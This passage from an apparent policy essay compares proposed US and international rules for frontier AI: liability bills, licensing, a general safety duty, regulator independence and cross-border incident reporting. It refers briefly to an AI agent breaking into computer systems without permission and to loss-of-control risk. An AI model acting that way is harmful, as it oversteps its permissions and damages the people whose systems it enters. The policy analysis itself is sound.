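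U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari back bills that would go much further by creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers could not train advanced models until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This restriction works like a hammer provision, because delay by the regulator would hurt the industry and make companies eager to see the department staffed. However, many members of Congress would find the penalty too severe to vote for.

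Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a new authority to license AI companies. Her framework is the closest American proposal to Britain's senior manager regime. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was safe and obeyed the rules. Each company would have a chief safety officer who reported to the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It is easier to prove that an executive signed a false statement than that she failed to take reasonable steps. But a vague statement may be hard to prove false, and companies' lawyers would have good reason to keep it vague.

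Jayapal's framework also includes a version of the general safety duty, since it would legally require AI companies to identify and prevent systemic risks. The framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company."

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a less drastic framework on 7 October. According to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026), it targets "catastrophic" risks. It would rely on enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

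### Who should pay, and must states protect life?

Trahan has also published a discussion draft, the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue a developer in federal court if its AI system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. This could stop a developer from arguing in its defence that nobody at the company meant the agent to break into a computer system. But hacking laws usually depend on what the accused knew, so judges would have to decide what it means for an agent to know that it lacks permission.

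Two other proposals use product liability, the law on defective goods. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and companies that deploy AI liable if they misuse it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would sometimes let victims win without proving negligence. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, either might have to pay the full amount, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains.

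Under these three proposals, victims could still have several parties to sue, whereas nuclear law makes only the operator liable. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed applying the full nuclear approach to catastrophic AI accidents, with frontier developers in place of nuclear operators. This suits accidents during a developer's own tests, because the developer is then the only operator. It is less convincing once thousands of other companies have adapted the developer's AI model, since they would have less reason to be careful if only the developer were liable.

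Some lawyers argue that governments already have a duty to act. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, concluded in 2018 that states must address conditions in society that may directly threaten life. The legal scholar Silja Voeneky has argued that human rights should guide how governments deal with existential and catastrophic risks.

Applying this to a particular AI model would be difficult. The British government could hardly tell the European Court of Human Rights that it didn't know about loss of control, since one of its departments lists the risk in a register. But a claimant would have to show that the danger was real and immediate, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

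### The case against a single named owner

A company could name a junior manager as risk owner and dismiss her after the first disaster. TSB was a milder case, in which only one executive paid a fine.

The law could make this harder in several ways. It could require the owner to be whoever runs the research and can stop a test, and make the chief executive the default owner if the company names nobody suitable. The company should remain liable too, so that dismissing one person doesn't end the matter. If the owner asks in writing for more staff and her superior refuses, the superior should be held responsible for that decision. After a catastrophe, the public might still blame the person whose name it knows, but investigators would have a record of who refused which requests.

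Overlap can also be useful. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication makes an organisation more reliable, as a second set of brakes does for a car. If each of two regulators misses one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred.

The calculation depends on both regulators working as hard as they would alone. If each relaxes because the other is watching, and starts to miss 40 dangerous models in a hundred, 16 in a hundred will get past both. A single regulator that misses ten in a hundred would do better. The calculation also depends on the regulators' mistakes being independent, which they won't be if both rely on the same verifier's report.

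However, one agency can answer for the risk while others keep the power to act if it fails. The original FRONTIER Act does worse here than Trahan's rewrite because it would take away many of the states' own rules, though it would let state attorneys general enforce the federal ones.

### Can regulators be independent and expert enough?

A lead agency that also promotes AI may favour speed. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because the Commerce Department exists partly to help American business. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term, and would alone decide whether to halt a model.

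The department's record on chip exports gives some reason for concern. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers criticised it in November for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a company suspected of helping advanced chips reach China. A spokesman replied that the department had followed proper procedure. Supporters of the bill can fairly say that Commerce already has experts who test models, but that is a reason to keep the experts and doesn't show that the same secretary should hold the emergency power.

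Regulators may also know too little to judge what a developer tells them. Britain's regulator for tall buildings struggled to find specialists, and AI companies can pay AI specialists far more than governments do. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by licensing private verifiers. But the Under Secretary must first decide whether each part of a verifier's plan is adequate, which also takes expertise.

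Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit people who understand frontier models. Companies might be less open with the institute if it could punish them. A legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act gives to verifiers, would make the institute less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

The strongest objection to a general safety duty is that good practice for frontier AI is still unsettled. A developer might be prosecuted for an honest guess about what good practice requires, or the whole industry might adopt a cheap precaution and call it standard practice.

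This objection matters much less for ordinary failures. Engineers already know how to limit which websites a program can reach, record what it does and review those records. A general duty could cover these precautions now, while developers addressed the unsettled questions in safety cases that experts could challenge. Without any duty, developers would still guess at the answers to those questions, but they would not have to justify their guesses to anybody.

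### When the developer is in another country

Australia can set conditions for selling to Australians, even though it can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco. It could require OpenAI to report break-ins and keep its records as a condition of offering ChatGPT in Australia, even if an unreleased model caused the break-in.

The United States is considering a similar method. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would bar a foreign developer from deploying any AI system in the country until it named a representative to receive legal papers. The EU already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative.

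These conditions work only on companies that want customers in Australia. They would do little about a developer that sold nothing there, or about a model that people could download free from a foreign website. A small country also has to consider whether a company might leave its market. In these cases, Australia can secure its own computers and ask the developer's government for help.

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, that government would probably have known about the Medicare breach. But the bill would restrict incident reports to people with a specific need to see them, and it doesn't require the Under Secretary to tell foreign governments anything.

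Countries could fill this gap by agreeing to each name one national office that the others could reach at any hour, as they already do for disease outbreaks. The agreement could also require each office to pass on a warning within 24 hours and tell the developer to keep its evidence. Under such an agreement, if OpenAI had reported the breach to Washington within 72 hours of finding it, Services Australia could have learned of it about four days after the discovery.

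Such an agreement would help governments act faster but give them little new power. Australia still could not inspect an American developer, and an office without domestic laws behind it might only pass on messages. Governments would also have to trust one another's reports, which is hardest between rivals. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill that would let American AI labs, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety measures, tests and verification methods. Those methods might eventually let each country check on the other's developers, but neither government would have to accept responsibility for harm in the other country.
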